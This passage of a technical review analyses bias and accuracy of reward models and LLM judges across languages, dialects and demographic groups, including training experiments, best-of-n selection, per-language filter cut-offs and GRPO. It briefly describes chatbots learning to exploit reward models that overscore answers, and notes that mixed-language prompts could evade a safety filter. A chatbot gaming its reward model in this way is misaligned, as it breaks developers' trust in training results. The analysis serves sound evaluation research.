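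The two numbers are on different scales, so the larger number for the offset doesn't mean that the offset is larger. Effect sizes for paired scores are usually in units of the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If that is so here, an effect size of 1.03 means that the mainstream version got the higher score in about 85% of pairs. It doesn't show how large the penalty was compared with the gap between good and bad answers, so it can't be converted into a change in the criterion.

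The offset also had no consistent direction in text that people wrote, possibly because the reward models were penalizing clumsy conversions rather than the dialect. Speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at 3.01 out of 5. The human-written texts were also an imperfect test, because they were mostly tweets and had no prompts, unlike the text that reward models normally score.

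Clumsy conversion could also explain some of the lost accuracy. Mire and colleagues could not check this because they had no human-written pairs of better and worse answers. A useful control would be to add the same number of odd spellings to mainstream English and measure how far accuracy falls.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) tests for an offset differently, by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the dialect of the prompt, with 1,200 comparisons per reward model. The penalty for the African American English prompt varied with the task and the model. The researchers also had reward models score single words as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words found only in the African American English texts scored higher than words found only in the standard ones. So reward models do not seem to apply one fixed penalty to the dialect.

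For other dialects, the published measures often don't separate the two faults. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) compares a judge's marks with human marks in Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati Arabic, and finds average differences mostly below one point. This measure would give the same result for a judge that always marks 0.8 too high as for one that is randomly 0.8 too high or too low.

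### Reward models and demographic groups

A test can represent a group in the prompt, in the answer, or among the people who supply the labels. Changing the group named in the prompt gives the clearest evidence of an offset in scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes an experiment in which Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored identical answers to prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. Scores were systematically higher when the prompt said "white" or "male". Since the answers were identical, their quality can't explain the difference. Like a language offset, this kind of offset matters mainly when answers are filtered with a single cut-off.

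*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares the average rewards that eight reward models give to different groups' texts. It finds significant differences in all eight models, with a similar pattern in most. The models may be scoring some groups' texts higher or lower regardless of quality, but the texts may also differ in quality, so the averages alone can't establish unfair treatment.

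*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited image reward models using sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. Two models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked pictures of white people highest, even when the text to be matched was a negative word such as "dishonest". An offset would produce this pattern. The researchers also altered images to raise their HPS score. Of the images that originally showed people who were not white, 89% then showed someone the researchers' classifier labelled white.

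Another model, VQAScore, ranked white people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones. A constant added to white people's scores can't produce that pattern, because it would raise their scores for both kinds of description. The pattern is better described as a stereotype about which words fit which people. None of these tests measures whether the models distinguish good pictures from bad equally well for every group.

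Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, measured how often each of nine reward models agreed with people grouped by age, gender, religion, location and other traits. They used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people rated chatbots' replies to their own prompts. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement was 7.8 to 16.1 points for religion, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 0.8 to 5.6 for gender.

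Some of these gaps are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because the largest gap among many small groups will be wide by chance alone. The data has more religious groups than genders, and one reward model's 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant. But many of the other gaps were significant. They come from pairwise choices, so an offset that applied to all of a group's answers can't explain them. They could still mean either that the reward model was worse at recognising good answers or that the group wanted something different.

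In a separate test, Li and colleagues had chatbots such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group. The average reward was −6.33 for non-religious perspectives, −7.08 for Muslim ones and −7.23 for Buddhist ones. The answers differed in content, and a chatbot may imitate a Buddhist poorly, so this test also can't show whether the gap is an offset or a difference in quality. If it is an offset, it is more harmful than a language offset, because answers from different perspectives are compared on the same prompt and a penalty on one of them changes the ranking.

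Li and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models to give such answers equal scores. For one model, the average gap between groups in their agreement with the model fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 91.6% to 81.8%. The smaller gap is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because a reward model that scored answers at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap.

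### A different standard or weaker perception

When a reward model disagrees with a group's choices, it may either fail to detect what makes one answer better or detect it but weight it differently than the group does. Pairwise accuracy can't show which is the case.

Suppose that answers differ in factual accuracy and in warmth, and that the two are unrelated. A group judges answers by 0.8 times accuracy plus 0.6 times warmth. Evaluator S (for "standard") perceives both perfectly but scores only factual accuracy. Evaluator P (for "perception") uses the group's own standard, but its view of how two answers differ includes random error three quarters as large as the real differences. In both cases, the difference in the evaluator's scores has a correlation ρ of 0.8 with the difference in the group's. If these differences follow bell curves, the evaluator and the group pick the same answer with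 probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

which is 79.5% for both. Only particular kinds of pairs reveal which evaluator is which:

| Pairs | Evaluator S (different standard) | Evaluator P (weaker perception) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Answers that differ only in factual accuracy | 100% | 76% |
| Answers that differ only in warmth | 50% | 71% |

Better data about the group's preferences could train Evaluator S to reward warmth. Evaluator P already rewards the right qualities but needs to identify them more accurately in the answers.

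This is why items with factual answers are useful. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used both kinds of item. On opinion surveys, which have no right answers and so reveal only a model's standards, the seven reward models tested best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Another test describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing, states that the Christian confessed, and asks who probably planted the bomb. A reward model that prefers "the Muslim" is wrong by anyone's standard, and some of the seven tended to choose stereotyped answers in this test.

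Elle also told reward models whose preferences to follow, and found no evidence that this moved them away from their existing biases. Evaluator S should improve when given such an instruction, if it can follow one. But classifier reward models learn to score answers, not to follow instructions about scoring, so this result doesn't show which fault they have.

*The Culture Within* (2026) turned a question of taste into one of fact by asking judges whether an answer followed a documented cultural norm, whether or not they would endorse the norm. Annotators marked 59.0% of the 105 labels yes, and a Gemma-based judge marked 48.6% yes. The published agreement figures imply that this judge accepted 79% of the answers that annotators accepted and 5% of the others. That gives a d′ of about 2.5 and a criterion of +0.4, so the judge was fairly accurate but strict. The sample is small, and the 5% comes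 from only two answers.

Many questions can't be made factual, so their labels have to come from members of the group being studied. *Jury Duty* (2026) compares judge models that can read images with separate pools of human raters from different cultures. If a judge matches American raters well and Korean raters badly on the same items, it can evidently tell the answers apart and is probably applying an American standard. If it matches neither group, the more likely problem is that it can't tell the answers apart well.

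M-RewardBench shows that labels taken from another language can conflict with speakers' judgments. The Spanish speakers who first checked its English labels disagreed with them on a fifth of the items. An evaluator that matched every English label would therefore have disagreed with those speakers just as often, even if it understood every item correctly.

Gureja and colleagues also include three Indonesian examples. In one, a user asks what happens if someone deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills. The answer marked as better is a refusal, and the other warns that an overdose can cause serious complications or death. In the text, Gureja and colleagues describe the three examples as cases where a native speaker reversed the English preference, but in the caption they describe them as cases where a reward model disagreed with the native speaker.

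Preferring the warning is not especially Indonesian, and plenty of Americans might choose it too. Like most of the early disagreements over the benchmark's labels, this one is about whether to refuse, so it may reflect a dispute over safety policy more than a difference between cultures. To find out, the researchers would have needed English speakers to label the same items without being told the test's purpose.

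When members of a group disagree about which answer is better, an evaluator cannot match all of their labels. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 95% of people in one group prefer the same answer, while 80% do in another. An evaluator that always picks the majority's choice will agree with individuals 95% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second. The 15-point gap comes from greater disagreement within the second group, not from the evaluator being less able to tell its good answers from bad or applying an outside standard. Researchers can detect this by measuring how often group members agree with one another. In this example, two people would agree on 90.5% of pairs in the first group and 68% in the second.

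*CuBEs* (2026), a set of behavioural tests for 12 cultures, follows this approach. It has at least five annotators from each culture and reports their agreement separately for each culture. Li and colleagues did not account for disagreement within groups when they found gaps between religions, so some of those gaps could exist because members of some groups disagree more among themselves. This is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within each country they surveyed.

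## Experiments that change the training data or the model

Evaluators tend to do worse in languages with less text online, but this correlation can't show why. A language that is rare on the web usually also has few preference pairs and few available annotators. To separate these possible causes, researchers have to change one of them, retrain the evaluator and test it again.

### Four possible causes

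The cause could lie in pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. A reward model built on a language model trained on little Swahili may process Swahili poorly. In that case, pretraining on more Swahili text should help, even without preference data. Reward models built on different language models should also differ in how well they judge Swahili answers, even after training on the same preference pairs.

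Tokenization, the splitting of text into words or pieces of words called tokens, could add to the problem. URM splits Hebrew into many more tokens than English, so it has to combine more fragments to interpret each word. If this makes the model less accurate, a better tokenizer should help even with the same amount of training text.

Preference datasets are mostly in English, which suggests that reward models judge underrepresented languages less well because they are trained on too few preference pairs in those languages. If so, replacing English pairs with equally good Swahili ones should improve a model's judgments of Swahili.

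Labels could also be wrong more often in some languages. Suppose annotators choose the better answer with probability p, and careless checking or bad translation then reverses a random share ε of the labels. The better answer ends up with the "chosen" label with probability

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

and the best gap between the two scores, by the formula given earlier, is ln(p′ / (1 − p′)). If p is 90%, the best gap is 2.2 with no reversed labels and 1.05 with 20% reversed. The better answer still scores higher, so with unlimited data random errors would only compress the scores. With limited data they also lower discriminability, because each pair carries less information. The number of pairs needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so 20% noise calls for about 2.8 times as many. Systematic errors are worse. If translation regularly garbles the better answer, the reward model learns the wrong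 preference, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

### English pairs against translated pairs

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when preference pairs are plentiful in another language. They took 86,000 English pairs from five public datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, all from the same language model, and tested them on translations of RewardBench. Each cell in the table shows accuracy after training on English pairs, then after training on pairs in the test language.

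| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.3% / 75.0% | 78.1% / 75.5% | 80.1% / 81.0% |
| Italian | 79.0% / 73.0% | 79.0% / 75.8% | 80.0% / 79.1% |
| Korean | 71.6% / 67.3% | 72.8% / 68.5% | 73.3% / 72.7% |
| Chinese | 70.2% / 65.6% | 72.2% / 69.4% | 70.7% / 69.6% |

With the two smaller models, English pairs gave better results in every language, by 4 points on average (the paper gives 3 to 4%). With the 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage shrank to 0.4 points.

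A shortage of training pairs alone can't explain this. All 15 reward models did best in English, whatever language they were trained in. The Llama reward model trained only on Korean, with 86,000 pairs, was right on 67.3% of Korean pairs and 79.6% of English ones.

Pretraining could still explain the gap, since only 8% of the pretraining text for the Llama 3 series was multilingual. But English is also the only language for which the test wasn't translated, which probably widened the gap.

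Training on Korean narrowed Llama's accuracy gap between English and Korean from 18.4 points to 12.3, but only because accuracy fell more in English (10.4 points) than in Korean (4.3 points). The gap can therefore narrow even when the reward model gets worse in both languages.

Hong and colleagues' explanation is that training on English disturbs the language model least. They gave the models the same reading passages in five languages and compared the internal representations, the lists of numbers that encode each passage. Training on Korean made the representations of the five versions much more alike than in the original model, while training on English changed them little. The evidence is a correlation across a handful of models. Similar representations also may not be harmful, since the passages mean the same thing in every language.

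Bad translation could also explain part of the result. Most of the English advantage comes from the Reasoning section, and without it the advantage for the two smaller models falls from 4 points to about 1.5. The Llama reward model trained on Chinese got 86.6% of the English Reasoning pairs right, so it could judge maths and code, but it got only 52.6% of the Chinese ones right. The Llama model trained on English got 79.3% of the same Chinese pairs right, so those pairs were possible to judge. Machine translation may have garbled code and formulas in the Chinese training data and taught the model misleading cues.

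Ordinary chat in Chinese was an exception. The English-trained Llama model scored 54.7% (a d′ of 0.2), close to chance, while the Chinese-trained one scored 68.7% (0.7). But the Korean-trained one scored 68.4%, so the improvement was not specific to training on Chinese pairs.

None of these four languages is low-resource, and transfer may be weaker in languages that are. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train chatbots, not evaluators, in eleven languages. For Swahili and Telugu, training in other languages carried over less well and training in the language itself helped more.

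### Judges trained in Basque

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, included Basque, a language with much less text. They translated 100,000 English examples of scored answers into Spanish and Basque, then trained three 8-billion-parameter models on each language separately and on all three together. The test had 500 answers in each language, and professional translators had corrected the translations. The table shows the average correlation between the judges' scores and the reference scores.

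| Training data | Tested in English | Tested in Spanish | Tested in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.567 |
| English | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.636 |
| Spanish | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.671 |
| Basque | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.766 |

Training in the language itself clearly helped here. The judges must have become better at ranking answers, because correlation ignores constant offsets in scores. The gap between English and Basque fell from 0.204 with English training to 0.116 when each language had its own 100,000 examples, so equal amounts of data did not close it. Training on all three languages cut it to 0.027, partly because the judges got worse in English.

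Training on all three languages instead of English alone raised the correlation by 0.130 in Basque and 0.122 in Spanish, so Basque, the lower-resource language, gained only slightly more.

Training judges in the test language also improved the level and spread of their scores. If the marks from 1 to 5 are equally common in the test, their variance is 2, and a judge with correlation r can't have a mean squared error below 2(1 − r²). For English-trained judges in Spanish, that minimum is about 1.1, but their error was 2.1. The difference must come from scores that were too high, too low or wrongly spread. Training on Spanish lowered the minimum to about 0.8 and the error to 1.1. By this rough calculation, better level and spread account for about 70% of the reduction in error in Spanish and about half in Basque.

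Both teams machine-translated their training data, so translation alone doesn't explain why own-language data helped here and not in Hong and colleagues' experiment. Zubiaga and colleagues used larger models and kept the marking instructions in English, which they had found to work better than translating them, and either choice may have contributed. Their test answers were also produced in the same way as their training data, with GPT models writing answers to deserve a particular mark. On a different test with human marks, the same kind of training made the larger models worse, so some of the gains may be specific to answers produced this way.

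### Changing the language model underneath

One of Zubiaga and colleagues' three models, Latxa, is a version of Llama with further training for Basque. Before Latxa was trained as a judge, its correlation was 0.745 in Basque, higher than the 0.724 average for models trained on Basque judgments. Its correlation in Spanish was only 0.266, so it was not a better judge in general. After training as a judge, it reached 0.805 in Basque and 0.836 in English. This is good evidence that competence in the language matters and that training on preference data helps further.

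*M-Prometheus* includes a similar comparison over more languages. The researchers trained four language models on the same English examples of judging.

| Language model | English RewardBench | M-RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70.8% | 64.5% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 75.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 78.2% |

Mistral was 6 points worse on the multilingual test, and Qwen was no worse. Each gap is approximate because the two averages weight the items differently. The preference data can't explain why the gaps differ. The share of non-English pretraining text doesn't fully explain it either, because EuroLLM and Aya had relatively high shares and Qwen still beat both. The models also have different tokenizers, so this comparison can't separate the effects of tokenization from those of pretraining.

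Changing the judging data had smaller effects. The researchers added French, Portuguese and Chinese examples to Qwen's English data. Average accuracy on MM-Eval was 64.6% with English data alone, 62.8% with translated examples added, and 64.8% with examples that Claude had written directly in those languages. Adding Greek and Hindi examples that Claude had also written directly raised accuracy to 66.2%. The quality of the extra data mattered at least as much as its quantity.

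Some of the gains were larger outside English. With all five languages added, accuracy on MM-Eval's Safety section rose from 68.5% to 84.8% in English (d′ from 0.7 to 1.5) and from 59.8% to 89.1% in Arabic (d′ from 0.4 to 1.7), although none of the new examples were in Arabic. But a stronger general preference for refusals would also produce this result. Accuracy on the Reasoning section fell, from 65.5% to 50.7% in Spanish.

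*Themis* (2026) compares code reward models trained on equal amounts of data from all programming languages, only widely used ones, only Python or only Java. Training on all languages worked best, but even the Python-only and Java-only models showed only small differences between languages. The paper attributes these small differences partly to the large amount of code in pretraining.

How well a language model knows a human language may also affect how much it learns from a set of labels in that language. *CREST* (2025) trained safety classifiers on Hindi, Kannada or Sindhi and tested them in 15 languages of the Indian subcontinent. Hindi, which has the most resources of the three, transferred best, and Sindhi transferred worst.

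### Training on 72 languages

Anugraha and colleagues ran the largest multilingual training experiment, training their mR3 judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. On a six-level scale of language resources, 61,150 of the examples are in languages at the top level and only 33 are in languages at the bottom three levels. The team kept an example only if its teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, got it right both when reasoning in English and when reasoning in the example's own language. This filter probably removed many hard examples in languages the teacher handles badly.

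The table shows how many points the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, gained from this training when it reasoned in English. INCLUDE contains multiple-choice knowledge questions and MGSM contains school maths problems, so scores on them are weaker evidence than M-RewardBench scores of how well a model grades chatbots' answers.

| Test | High-resource languages | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench | +2.6 | +3.4 | not covered |
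| INCLUDE | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| MGSM | +0.1 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

The gains were somewhat larger in languages with fewer resources. On M-RewardBench, d′ rose by about 0.26 in Hebrew and 0.07 in German. On maths, accuracy in the high-resource languages was already 94%, which left little room to improve.

On INCLUDE, Qwen3-4B gained 2.1 points in Telugu, Albanian, Malayalam and Nepali, and 1.5 points over all 44 languages. The training data contained none of those four languages, so preference pairs in them can't explain the gain there. The model may have learned to judge more carefully in general by copying the teacher's written reasoning. R3, an English-only predecessor, barely improved the same model on M-RewardBench (from 84.5% to 84.6%), but it had at most 14,000 training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

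Gains were much larger when the judge had to reason in the item's language. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on maths in the low-resource languages rose from 35.3% to 74.6%. Most of this gain fixed a weakness that developers can avoid by letting the judge reason in English, which gave 77.7% accuracy. The quality of the training text also mattered, as training on English reasoning translated into each language raised accuracy to only 50.9%.

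### Comparing verdicts across languages

*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) changes how a judge works without retraining it. The judge translates an item into several languages and decides separately in each whether the answer is right. If the verdicts conflict too much, it takes all of them and their written reasons as input and decides again, for up to three rounds. Half the answers in the test are wrong, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer, as it could in Fu and Liu's earlier test.

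On questions about cause and effect in 11 languages, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 85.5% to 88.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Qwen's gains were larger in low- and medium-resource languages, such as Quechua and Swahili, than in Italian and Chinese. Part of Qwen's gain came from reconsidering at all, since doing so in one language raised its accuracy to 60.7%.

Some of the rest could be a change in leniency, because accuracy on single answers depends on the criterion as well as d′. A judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time if its criterion is 0, but 65% if it is −0.75. Separate hit and false-alarm rates for each language would show whether leniency changed.

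Accuracy and consistency did not always rise together. When Qwen reconsidered in one language only, its accuracy on a test of story understanding rose from 74.5% to 75.6%, but agreement between languages (kappa) fell from 0.24 to 0.21. With the full method, accuracy peaked at three rounds while consistency kept rising. Fu and Liu had also found no stable link. Across five tasks, the correlation between accuracy and kappa ranged from −0.5 to 0.7. Training a judge only for consistency between languages could therefore make it less accurate.

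Fu and Lu argue that disagreement between languages contains useful information. As evidence, they show that judging in several languages produces at least one right verdict more often than judging several times in a single language. The improvement in final accuracy is better evidence, because random guessing also does very well on the first measure. Four coin tosses would include a right verdict 94% of the time.

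*Relic* (2025) proposes another way to avoid retraining, by giving a reward model a few examples in its input when it judges answers in Indian languages with little training data. If such methods work, some of the lost accuracy comes from how developers use the model rather than from what it failed to learn.

### A decisive experiment

It is still unclear how much of the accuracy that reward models lose in languages with little training data could be recovered with enough good preference pairs. Researchers could test this by training several reward models from the same language model, varying only the language of the pairs. The answers should be right or wrong in any language, like solutions to maths problems, and professional translators should produce every version so that the labels stay equally accurate.

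Researchers could set the share of Swahili pairs at 0%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%, keeping the total number of pairs fixed. The steps are closer together at the low end because the first examples from a group helped most in the face-recognition experiments. Researchers should also try adding Swahili pairs without removing English ones, because what a model learns from English pairs may carry over to Swahili.

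Researchers would then score good and bad answers in each language and report d′ and the criterion at one shared cut-off. With 2,000 test pairs per language, a d′ near 1.2 would have a sampling error of about ±0.09. Each training run would need several repetitions because the training loss doesn't fix the offset, which could differ between two runs on the same data. Bilingual people should judge the same pairs to check that translation preserved the difference between good and bad answers.

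If a shortage of Swahili training pairs is the cause, d′ in Swahili should rise towards the English value as the Swahili share of the training data grows. If only the criterion moves, the extra pairs have changed an offset, which a developer could have subtracted without them. If d′ levels off well below the English value, the researchers could repeat the experiments after further pretraining on Swahili text, and again with the same text and a new tokenizer. They could measure the effect of label noise by deliberately reversing 10% or 20% of the Swahili labels.

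The computing would be affordable, since Hong and colleagues trained their reward models on four GPUs. Most of the money would go to translation.

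## Effects on selection, filtering and training

The harm from an offset or a loss of discriminability depends on how a developer uses the scores. Compression, for example, can slow reinforcement learning even when it doesn't change which answer scores highest.

### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of σ, the scores correlate with quality at ρ, and both follow bell curves. An answer that scores z standard deviations above average is then better than average by ρzσ, on average. So the expected gain over a single random answer is

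gain = ρ · σ · E[max of n standard normals]

where the last term is how far the highest of n scores lies above the average, in standard deviations.

| Number of answers | E[max] | Gain at ρ = 0.8 | Gain at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45σ | 0.23σ |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82σ | 0.41σ |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.14σ | 0.57σ |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41σ | 0.71σ |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.66σ | 0.83σ |

An evaluator with a ρ of 0.8 ranks two random answers to the same prompt correctly 79.5% of the time, and one with a ρ of 0.4 does so 63% of the time. Making up the difference by sampling takes many more answers, because the expected highest score rises slowly as answers are added. An evaluator with a ρ of 0.4 has to choose from about 32 answers to match the gain from choosing among four at 0.8, and from about 270 to match the gain from choosing among eight.

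Shifting every score by the same amount, or shrinking all the gaps between scores by the same factor, changes neither ρ nor which answer wins. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, however close its scores are.

The gain also depends on σ. If the quality of a chatbot's answers varies more in Swahili than in English, there is more to gain from choosing well, so a lower ρ in Swahili may not show up as a smaller gain.

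### Best-of-n outside English

Something like this may have happened in the experiments in *When Life Gives You Samples* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025). Two 8-billion-parameter chatbots each wrote five answers per prompt, and the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B picked one from each set. GPT-4o compared each pick with the answer the same chatbot wrote when it always chose the most probable next token. Picking from five improved the win rate by 6.4 points in English and 7.0 points in the other languages, all of which have plenty of training data.

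But the answers also varied more outside English. For one of the chatbots, Aya Expanse, the best of five answers to an open-ended prompt scored 39% above the standard answer in English, and the worst scored 51% below it. In other languages, the figures were 56% and 65%. If quality really varied by a third more, similar gains would imply a ρ about 18% lower than in English. This estimate is rough because the percentages are relative to the standard answer's score. If that score was lower in other languages, the percentages would be larger there even with the same spread.

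On school maths problems, having the reward model pick from five answers removed 35% of Aya's errors in English and 31% in other languages. For the other chatbot, Qwen3, the figures were 60% and 23%. The reward model isn't necessarily the cause of the difference, because it can't pick a correct answer when all five are wrong.

The same problem affects *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which tests harder maths in 55 languages. Two small maths models wrote two, four or eight solutions to each problem, and a 72-billion-parameter reward model chose one. On 30 problems from the American competition AIME, the smaller model's English score rose from 5 to 8 to 11 correct as the number of solutions grew. In many other languages, extra solutions brought little or no gain, and some results were worse than with a single solution.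 On an easier set of problems, the gains were consistent.

Son and colleagues suggest that the models wrote too few good solutions in other languages for the reward model to choose from, which could explain much of the lost accuracy. If each solution has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of eight will be right 57% of the time. If the chance is 2%, that falls to 15%, and even a perfect reward model could not pick a right solution more often than that. To find out how much accuracy was lost because of the reward model itself, researchers would need to report how often at least one solution was right in each language.

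Khairi and colleagues provide a cleaner test of selection with an LLM judge, which compared each candidate with the others in pairs. For non-English prompts, this improved the win rate by 8.1 points. The gain rose to 12.9 points when the judge was also given three English answers for comparison, but to only 9.7 when the three extra answers were in the prompt's own language. The judge chose from the same five candidates each time, so better candidates can't explain the increase. It seems a judge can recover some of its ability to tell good answers from bad without retraining.

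### Do benchmark scores predict these gains?

Son and colleagues checked whether reward models that do well on MM-Eval also do well at best-of-n. The chatbot Qwen2.5-3B wrote 32 solutions to each problem in a multilingual set from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and each of five reward models (7 to 13 billion parameters) picked one. MM-Eval scores explained 84.8% of the variation in the reward models' results (p = 0.0265). Scores on RewardBench and M-RewardBench explained almost none of it.

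Five models are too few to establish much. An R² of 0.848 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.99. The other two benchmarks' failure to predict is just as uncertain, because with five models a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one as high as 0.88. The two failures also count as roughly one. Gureja and colleagues found that RewardBench and M-RewardBench scores correlate at 0.92 across reward models, so if one benchmark predicts badly, the other probably will too.

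The five are probably the reward models from MM-Eval's main test. If so, they are not independent, because they include two closely related models, URM and Skywork-LLaMA-8B, as well as FsfairX and OffsetBias, an improved version of FsfairX.

If the correlation used MM-Eval's overall averages, it also depended heavily on the Safety section, which tests whether a reward model prefers refusals over harmful replies and has no obvious bearing on olympiad maths. Skywork-LLaMA-8B has the highest overall average of these five reward models, at 76.2%, and FsfairX is third, at 66.6%. Without the Safety section, FsfairX would come first with 79.7% and Skywork third with 74.8%.

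M-RewardBench may still predict practical results poorly. Its scores also explained little of the variation in the 17-model experiment with the cultural benchmark CARB. One reason could be that benchmark answers differ from those a reward model ranks in use. Razin and colleagues trained a reward model on a standard set of preference pairs. It correctly ranked 76.2% of answer pairs from that set but only 58.7% of pairs written by the chatbot they were about to train. Another reward model, trained on the chatbot's own answers, was less accurate on the standard pairs (63.0%) but more accurate on the chatbot's (66.0%).

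### Filters with a separate cut-off for each language

Separate cut-offs can correct an offset in scores, such as the one that contributed to the 43-point gap in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but they don't make a reward model better at telling good answers from bad.

Suppose a safety team will let through at most 1% of bad answers. In a language where d′ is 2.5, the filter can accept 57% of good answers, but in a language where d′ is 1.5, it can accept only 20%. The team could lower the cut-off in the second language until the filter accepts 57% of good answers there too, but it would then let through 9% of bad ones.

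Using a separate cut-off for each language also requires identifying the language correctly. Suppose an evaluator has a d′ of 2.5 in both English and Ukrainian but scores everything in Ukrainian one standard deviation higher. With the right cut-offs, the filter accepts 10.6% of bad answers in each language. If it mistakes a bad Ukrainian answer for English and applies the English cut-off, the chance of accepting it rises to 40%.

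If such mistakes affect a tenth of Ukrainian answers, the overall share of bad answers that the filter accepts rises only to 13.5%. But someone who wants a harmful answer could ask for a mixture of languages to cause them. If a language identifier labels Singlish as English, the filter will apply the English cut-off every time, so a developer who wants a separate cut-off for Singlish also needs a dialect detector.

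### Why reinforcement learning usually cancels an offset

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning, has the chatbot write a group of answers to each prompt. It turns each answer's reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If the reward model adds a constant to every Ukrainian score, the group's average rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change. RLOO, which Razin and colleagues use in their main experiments, subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the prompt, so the constant cancels there too.

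This stops working if the answers in a group are in different languages. Suppose a chatbot answers an English prompt four times in English and four times in Ukrainian. All eight answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the Ukrainian ones two points higher. Each Ukrainian answer then has an advantage of +1 and each English one −1, so training teaches the chatbot to answer English prompts in Ukrainian.

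In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) deliberately mix languages because a chatbot may know more about, say, Greek etiquette in one language than in another. Their reward measures how similar in meaning an answer is to a good reference answer. The similarity score for two texts with the same meaning depends on which languages they are in, so the raw rewards would favour some languages over others.

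The researchers tried two corrections. One subtracts a constant for each language pair, estimated from texts with the same meaning. The other replaces each score with its rank among earlier scores for that language pair, including scores for texts that don't match. Ranking can correct for compression as well as an offset, but neither method can improve the order of answers within a language. An answer in a language other than the one requested gets a reward of zero, so the chatbot can't gain by switching languages.

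Trained with this method, the small chatbot Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 32.2% over five multilingual benchmarks, compared with 30.4% when trained with ordinary GRPO. A small Llama model gained only 0.1 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections, because the method also changes which languages are used in training.

### Why a narrow spread of rewards slows learning

Reinforcement learning needs rewards that differ noticeably between the answers a chatbot is likely to write. If they are nearly equal, a change in the chatbot's behaviour hardly changes its expected reward, so each training step is tiny. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

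(reward variance)^(−1/3)

if everything else stays the same. Suppose a reward model ranks Swahili answers as well as English ones but with gaps a third as wide. The variance is then a ninth as large, and this minimum time is about twice as long for a chatbot trained on Swahili prompts. The actual slowdown could be greater.

The researchers also tested the idea in English, using a large reward model in place of human judgment to define the true reward. From it, they made a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave the answers similar scores. They used this model and five ordinary ones to train copies of a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters. The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones whose scores were more spread out.

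After one pass through the training data, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and at −0.40 with its accuracy. The negative correlation is largely due to including the artificial model, so it doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could even fall, as the chatbot learned to give answers that those models scored too highly.

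Compression can therefore harm multilingual training even when d′ and pairwise accuracy are unchanged. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same overall scale before comparing them. If a developer did this once for all languages together, the rewards would still have a narrower spread in Swahili than in English.

### Why rescaling amplifies noise

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group, so a narrow spread of rewards doesn't produce smaller advantages. For example, four English answers with rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2 get advantages of about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Four Swahili answers with rewards of 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02 get the same advantages.

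Scaling up small score differences during training helps if the Swahili answers really differ in quality and the reward model has only compressed its scores. But if the answers are equally good and the differences are noise, training pushes the chatbot towards a random answer as strongly as it would towards a much better one.

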